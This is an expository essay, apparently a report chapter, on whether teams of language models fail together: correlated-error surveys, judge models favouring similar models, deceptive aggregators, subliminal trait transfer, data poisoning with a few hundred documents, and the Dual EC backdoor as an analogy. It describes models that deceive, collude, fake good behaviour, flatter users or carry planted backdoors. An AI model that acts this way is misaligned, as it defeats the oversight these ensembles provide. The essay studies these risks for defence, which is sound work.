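The final aggregator can lose a right answer even when every member is honest. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *An Exact Generate-Transform Decomposition of Small-LLM Team Scaling Across Orchestration Architectures*, tested eight team designs with up to 30 model calls per question. Final accuracy equals the share of questions with at least one right initial answer, minus the share where later steps lose the right answer, plus the share that later steps solve when every initial answer is wrong.

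Increasing the number of calls from 3 to 30 raised accuracy by up to 17 points on arithmetic but by at most about 4 on multiple-choice tests. In most designs, extra members found more right answers, but later steps lost many of them. With 30 calls, a design with separate planners and solvers lost the right answer in 27.5% of the cases where a solver had found it. A chain, in which each model revises the previous one's answer, lost about 3% of right answers and corrected 29.2% of wrong ones.

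In six of the designs, a final model that reasoned about the answers still scored 7.8 to 13.3 points higher than choosing the most common answer. The bank could gain accuracy by using such a model, but if that model were deceptive, it would control every decision, just as a lone bad model would. The last reviser in a chain has the same power. In a majority vote, the order in which members answer does not matter as long as they answer separately.

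Wolf and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison with relying on one model. Honest advisers know the right answer, and deceivers always argue for a wrong one. A user who picked one of the six advisers at random and always followed it would therefore be right 83% of the time on average with one deceiver among the six, and 50% of the time with three.

With one deceiver, the team with the 70-billion-parameter aggregator scored 87.8%, slightly better than a random choice. With three, it scored 64.2% when the deceivers filled the second layer and 23.2% when they filled the first, so the same members did better or much worse than a random choice depending on their placement. A silent majority vote by the six advisers would have been right every time with one deceiver and could have tied with three. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the team, because the experiment did not let honest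 advisers name the answer they knew.

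## Surveys of whether different models fail together

If a bank buys five models from five different companies, the models may still make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.40 between small models from four families. Larger surveys compare the answers that dozens or hundreds of released models gave to the same questions.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards of model test scores. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

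| | HELM leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs above the random level | 97.5% | 100% |

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two strangers would probably also pick the same tempting option more than a third of the time. Agreement also varies a lot between questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had missed. On some, the models' answers were about as scattered as random guesses, while on others every model gave the same wrong answer.

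Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM, after controlling for accuracy. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Company names can therefore be a poor guide to which models fail together. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave and checking the result against real failures, instead of counting providers.

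Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate applicants' résumés, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the figure doesn't measure error alone. But if banks relied on similar models, an applicant wrongly refused by one bank would be less likely to find another that would lend.

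### A measure that allows for accuracy

Two good models agree on most questions because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each is right 80% of the time. If their answers are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. There are three wrong options, so they choose the same one on a third of that 4%, or 1.3% of all questions. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. κ is 0 when the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and negative when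 they agree less often.

An earlier measure, error consistency, counted two different wrong answers as agreement, but CAPA does not. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Observed agreement on a question is

Σₒ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o. A model that is 51% sure of an answer and one that is 49% sure of it then count as similar, even though their top choices differ.

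Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two large sets of questions, κ rose with accuracy, and it rose more steeply among models trained to follow instructions. A Falcon model and a Llama model had a κ of 0.04 in their base versions and 0.17 in their instruction-trained versions. Similar training data may be the reason. Preference training also raised the correlation between copies in Begin and colleagues' tests. When Goel and colleagues replaced the instruction-trained Falcon model with one that used a different architecture, κ fell to 0.07. In a comparison with a Mistral model, it fell from 0.16 to 0.06. However, the researchers tested only one alternative architecture.

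### Judges that favour similar models

Similar mistakes matter for oversight when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity (κ). Better models also tend to resemble good judges, so the researchers then controlled for the accuracy of the graded models. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

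In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues showed how shared mistakes can distort grading by using one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for other models. When the judge is wrong, it marks models that make the same mistake as correct and models that give the right answer as wrong. Weaker models therefore tended to score too high and stronger ones too low, and models from the judge's own company often gained most.

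The bank can't avoid this bias just by choosing a judge from another supplier. It also needs to measure how similar the judge is to the models it grades. The judges that Goel and colleagues tested had to give one-word verdicts, so the bias might be smaller with judges that work through each problem.

Differences between models also help when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' initial answers differed more. The link was much weaker, though still significant, after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy between the models.

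### Forecasts, legal questions and programs

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different developers, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that level, three forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the correlation.

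But Spiro's definition of error makes a high correlation likely. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. If two forecasters knew nothing about events that happen half the time, and independently picked random probabilities around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. The study's better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts can't remove a bias they all share. The study is a single-author preprint and used models that are now old.

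*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 answered only 84.3% correctly. If models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, had made independent errors, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Voting still beat the average model by about 10 points, so it would help someone who didn't know which model was best.

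At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, though not always the same one. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that voting cannot recover it. But the questions were multiple choice, and if all 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, which makes the 98.4% figure much less impressive.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested 67 models from 21 providers on difficult mathematics problems, which required them to write their own answers, so they couldn't rely on lucky guesses. For 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%, no model gave a correct answer. That is more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs of models would predict, though with so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A system that can only choose among its members' answers can't solve these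 problems, whichever rule it uses. On graduate-level science questions in free-text form, the share with no correct answer was 12.7%.

Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable by running several independently written versions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested this with programs written by language models. Different models' programs often failed on the same inputs, and unusual inputs made this worse. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, but some pairs of models were much less alike than others. The bank might therefore gain more from a carefully chosen pair than from a larger group.

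The same problem affects numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* compared 15 small models' average errors on each question and found an average correlation of 0.83 between models, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging all 15 models did not reduce these errors at all, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of almost 4. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same family did not have clearly more similar errors than models from different families.

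### How much is just difficulty?

Models may fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a yes-or-no test are hard, and each of two models has a 95% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 45% chance on a hard one, with errors that are otherwise independent. Both models are 70% accurate, so they would agree on 58% of the questions by chance. They actually agree on 70.5%, which gives a κ of 0.30, even though their only shared fault is that the same questions are hard for both.

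Researchers can allow for this with item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It predicts the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

F(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. F turns the total into a probability. The researchers subtract this prediction from each actual result and check whether the remaining errors are still correlated.

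Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, applied this method to results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median κ was 0.498, but the median correlation after the adjustment was −0.018, so most of the joint failure was consistent with shared difficulty. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 fresh questions, a small positive link between families remained. The large comparison covered only about 4% of the possible pairs, because the rest had too few questions in common. Zinner published the study on a website and lists a bot as co-author, so it carries less weight than the surveys by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, which appeared at ICML, a peer-reviewed conference.

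Goel and colleagues had also found that question difficulty was a minor factor. When they grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly, κ was about the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. But they asked why more accurate models are more alike, while Zinner asked how much joint failure remains once difficulty is removed. Difficulty could explain most of the overlap between models without explaining why the overlap grows with accuracy.

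The most useful analysis is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), a preprint that shares an author with Kim and colleagues' paper. It applied both ICML papers' measures to the leaderboard data, then used item response theory to account for item difficulty. This adjustment greatly reduced the correlations and made some slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues then showed that this adjustment can hide real similarity, because it infers each question's difficulty from the same models whose similarity it tests. They trained 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Analysed alone, the forests appeared unrelated, because the method treated the questions that forests get wrong as hard. Their similarity appeared only when the researchers added other kinds of model. The same thing happened with OpenAI's models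 on HELM. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible adjustment can explain away any pattern of joint failure.

In the extreme case of ten copies of one model, errors are correlated only because some questions are harder for that model than others. If question difficulty is estimated from those copies alone, adjusting for it would remove the whole correlation and make them look like ten independent models.

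In the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues found that models clustered more by developer and family than by strength in particular subjects. They conclude that some of the similarity among these models is real, but that the HELM data cannot settle the question. The ICML papers don't settle it either, and more leaderboard data may not help unless it includes models different enough to show which questions are hard for all models and which are hard only for one kind.

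The unadjusted correlation is the one to use for predicting how well five models will work together, because a vote fails whenever most of its members are wrong, whatever the reason. The adjusted correlation helps the bank judge whether changing suppliers would reduce joint failure. A new supplier would not fix the problems with three of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test. Two referred to a document that the models had not received, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself.

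### Shared mistakes and shared aims

None of these surveys measured misalignment. A misaligned model could answer every test question correctly and cause harm only when an opportunity arose. Two models could misremember the same law while one tries to help the user and the other hides a backdoor, so a high κ is not evidence that they would collude. Two models with very different factual errors could both have learned to flatter users because their developers rewarded the same kind of approval, so a low κ does not guarantee that either would expose the other.

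Error surveys are more relevant to whether honest models can catch a fault. If the bank's critic model tends to miss the same security holes as the model that writes its software, it may miss planted holes as well as accidental ones. To test this directly, researchers would have to give many companies' models the same planted fault and record which ones detected it.

Ordinary test questions also leave out problems that affect every model at once. When Zinner gave a group of models inputs with severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became about four times as common. Even models whose usual errors are unrelated may fail together if they all receive the same bad input.

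### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Models from different companies could also go wrong in the same way because their developers use the same methods to align them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examined whether seven such methods could fail under the same conditions. If they could, combining them would add little protection.

Three of the methods train a model on judgments of its answers: human feedback, AI feedback, and weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor. The others are

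- debate
- representation engineering, which finds and alters a network's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among AI helpers and then trains a better model on the combined work.

The next table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts. "Fails" means a condition creates a real chance of failure. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share a column because they received identical verdicts.

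| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback, weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay for costly safety measures | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
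| AI systems collude | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Narrow bad training causes broad misbehaviour | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |

The three feedback methods require few extra resources and fit current practice, but they share five failure conditions. Combining them may therefore give much less protection than one would expect from the number of safeguards. Debate and representation engineering share only the last of these conditions, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

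Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning, not experiment, and call their analysis exploratory. The table does not include how likely each condition is, and two methods with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. Some verdicts are also debatable. Dung and Mai credit debate with exposing models that fake good behaviour, but they rely on proofs that leave open whether training produces honest debaters. They also warn that the helpers in iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, although their table lists the method as holding up under both conditions. No developer has trained a leading model with iterated amplification, and Scientist AI is still a proposal, so researchers have had little chance to find out how either would fail in practice.

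## What an attacker or owner has to control

An attacker who takes over the bank's five models one at a time needs three of them to win a majority vote. It is easier to target something that all five depend on, such as the aggregator, the base model developers adapted them from, their training data, or the company that runs them.

An attacker who controls the aggregator can set the output directly, whatever the members do. An attacker who controls only a member has to mislead the aggregator. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, a deceptive model placed just before the aggregator halved a team's accuracy. Tampering is easier to detect when the aggregator is simple. If the bank saves all five estimates, an auditor can recalculate their average and compare it with the output. This check doesn't work for a language model that reads five explanations and writes a sixth, because the auditor has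 no correct result to compare it with.

A company that runs all the parts controls the aggregator and every member's instructions and updates. It can also withdraw a service from every customer at once. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) had to use different models from the original study because OpenAI no longer offered the fine-tuning service that study had used. A bank that downloads models and runs them itself avoids later changes by the supplier, but keeps any faults already in them.

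### One ancestor or ten

Suppose a bank uses ten components with equal votes, and each base model has an independent 5% chance of containing a backdoor that passes to every component adapted from that model.

| | One shared ancestor | Ten separate ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of components with a backdoor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one has a backdoor | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that a majority have one | 5% | about 3 in a million |

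If the components have separate ancestors, the bank is more likely to have at least one bad component, but bad components are far less likely to control the vote. Separate ancestors are therefore safer if the components only vote, but riskier if each component can move money on its own, because an attacker then needs only one backdoor.

The right-hand column also assumes that faults do not spread from one model to another and are not planted in several models at once. Experiments on trait transmission and data poisoning have tested both assumptions.

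### Traits that pass between models

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before the training.

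Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different base models. Their mathematical analysis suggests why. If two models start with the same parameters, then under suitable conditions, training one to imitate the other moves its parameters toward the other's, whatever the data is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to the model, so it is less useful for imitating a different one.

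In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which shared properties matter. They gave small language models a preference for an animal, trained student models on lists of numbers those models generated, and compared them with control students trained on lists from models without the preference. The next table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control, and the typical gain among those students.

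| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

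Transfer was much more common and usually much stronger between models with a shared ancestor, but it also occurred without one. Shared ancestry gave no such advantage in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next token. In one set of these tests, a preference passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers increasingly use this method, so separate ancestry may protect less than the tests with number lists suggest. Most of the detailed tests used models with only 160 million parameters, and the traits were harmless preferences.

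A trait can also survive repeated copying. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on number lists the first model had generated, and repeated the step ten times. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the next in 55.6% of answers and the tenth-generation models in 21.1%. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of their three starting models for producing plenty of usable data.

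When Vo and colleagues removed the instructions that normally precede a conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed the trait. An auditor who tested only their answers under those conditions would have missed it.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect too fragile to be a dependable channel. In their tests, it usually weakened or vanished when the instructions changed, and it disappeared when training adjusted all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set. However, Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they adjusted all the parameters of a small model. The replication study found almost no effect in one of the models it tested.

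For ten components with one ancestor, the main danger is training them on each other's outputs, which could let a compromised component influence the other nine through data that looks harmless. Ten components with separate ancestors would be less exposed to this when they train on ordinary outputs, but not immune. Components that only read each other's messages don't change their parameters, so they can mislead each other but cannot pass on traits this way. The bank can prevent this transfer by never training one component on another's outputs.

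### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition of harmful examples to a model's training data. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write gibberish after a particular phrase.

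Inserting 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. One hundred documents were not enough for any model. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered most. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

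Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that making a model produce gibberish is easier than bypassing its safety measures. It adds that attackers are limited more by the difficulty of getting any documents into a developer's data than by the number they need.

Separate training sources make it harder for an attacker to affect a majority of models. If 250 documents are enough to affect a model, an attacker could affect ten models that share an ancestor by getting 250 documents into that ancestor's training data, although later training might weaken the effect. If the ten models had separate ancestors and separate data, the attacker would need to place 1,500 documents across six sources to affect a majority. Writing the documents would be easy, but the attacker would need access to all six sources.

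Separate companies often train on the same data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that the web archive Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. They estimate that text posted by outsiders on other people's websites could reach 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents and still pass a typical developer's filters. Wikipedia makes up about half that share of Dolma 3.

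Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, left about 40% of the bias in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. Larger models may therefore lose more of this kind of bias later, even if their size does not prevent poisoning.

Mixing suspect data with clean data is not a reliable defence. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German generated 5,000 number lists. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it did so in 72% of answers to prompts containing a trigger name. The clean lists lacked the name, and its absence apparently taught the student to associate the name with German. A similar effect appeared with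 data that no teacher model had written, so the effect does not always require a shared ancestor. A developer who tests each contributor's data separately could miss a backdoor that appears only in the mixture.

If a common source plants the same backdoor in most of the members, neither majority voting nor consensus sampling offers much protection.

### A random-number standard with a backdoor

Kalai and colleagues use the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, as an example of a hidden fault. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make the secret keys that protect messages and payments. Dual EC turns a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers, using two fixed points on a mathematical curve, called P and Q. Whoever chose the points could have kept a secret that let them predict all later outputs from one public output.

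*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) casts doubt on Kalai and colleagues' claim that the Dual EC generator looked like the best design when NIST adopted it. The generator was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and its output was measurably biased. Cryptographers published criticisms in March and May 2006, and NIST approved the generator in June. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, had written in a draft that the mathematics was at "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from experts, including the NSA's. When Kelsey asked where the point Q came from, another participant replied that Q could have been generated in the same way as a standard point, but that the NSA had rejected this.

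NIST's standard contained four random number generators, so software companies could have avoided Dual EC. But RSA Security made Dual EC the default in a widely used software library, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million in a deal to do so. Dozens of other commercial libraries also included Dual EC.

Approval by several standards bodies gave no independent check either, because the American and international standards took Dual EC from the same source. The international body ISO had been preparing a standard without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. The United States objected and supplied its own text, which included Dual EC with the same P and Q as the American standard, and ISO adopted that text.

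In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed publicly how the backdoor in Dual EC could work, but NIST kept the generator because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret. Newspapers reported in September 2013 that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm the backdoor, and NIST advised against using Dual EC that autumn (Kelsey 2015). During those six years, anyone with the secret could have predicted keys in products that used the generator.

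Threatpost reported that outside experts found NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and paid too little attention to critics. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recommended that NIST hire more specialists who could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It also encouraged open competitions.

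Using several generators could have limited the damage. If each product had picked one of the four at random, about a quarter of products would have been exposed. A product could also have run Dual EC alongside a sound generator with a separate secret starting value and combined their outputs bit by bit, giving 1 when the two bits differed and 0 when they matched. Someone who could predict Dual EC still could not have predicted the result. This method needs only one sound generator, while a majority vote needs most of its members to be sound. It works because any unpredictable number will do, so it would not help a bank combine loan decisions.

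### Traders who want to move the price

An attacker can try to buy influence in a market. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in a 2009 paper that such manipulation can make prices more accurate. Suppose a share pays $1 if an event happens, the event has a 70% chance of happening, and a manipulator pushes the price down to 50 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance expects to gain 20 cents on each share bought at that price. The chance to profit from the manipulator's losses gives other traders a reason to correct the price and look for better information.

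In Hanson and Oprea's model, the other traders know that a manipulator may be present but are unsure what price it wants. They allow for its average target price, so that average doesn't shift the market price, and their uncertainty about the target makes information more valuable. The argument also requires that traders can get more information, have enough money to act on it, and can trust the market to settle bets correctly. An attacker who controls settlement can decide which traders make money without trading.

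Begin and colleagues' market did not meet these conditions. Its honest traders were copies of one model with limited money and a fixed betting rule, so they could not do more research in response to manipulation. A market inside an AI system would probably have the same weakness unless new traders with different information could join.

### Many suppliers or a few

The writer Ramez Naam prefers a world in which almost everyone has access to powerful models over one with a single dominant AI, built by whichever trustworthy group gets there first. He argues that plural societies have been more resilient and that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He expects accidents and misuse, but says that those who consider AI too dangerous for wide access have to prove it. A reader replied that a diverse supply of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would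 not make the world safer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case for concentration in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that start-ups could not protect the most advanced models from foreign intelligence services, and that a project led by the US government would have to take over the models' development.

The two sides mainly worry about different threats. If each of ten suppliers has an independent 5% chance of having its model stolen, there is about a 40% chance that at least one model will be stolen. A single well-guarded supplier looks safer if one stolen model could cause a catastrophe. But if the threat is an owner who abuses control, ten suppliers look safer, because no single owner controls all the models and users have alternatives.

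The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much harm one system can do before others stop it. Naam's examples of earlier technologies include the printing press and the mobile phone, and one person could usually do only limited harm with either. The case for concentration assumes a competent and trustworthy supervisor. Dual EC gives reason to doubt that assumption, because its backdoor apparently came from the agency whose expertise NIST trusted.

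Counting companies can also overstate how many independent suppliers there are, because companies may train on the same web archive or adapt the same base model. Suppose the bank gives equal weight to models from five companies, three of which adapted the same open model. The effective number by influence is 5 when counted by company, but only about 2.3 when counted by base model, because the weights are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A backdoor in the shared base model could control three of the five votes.
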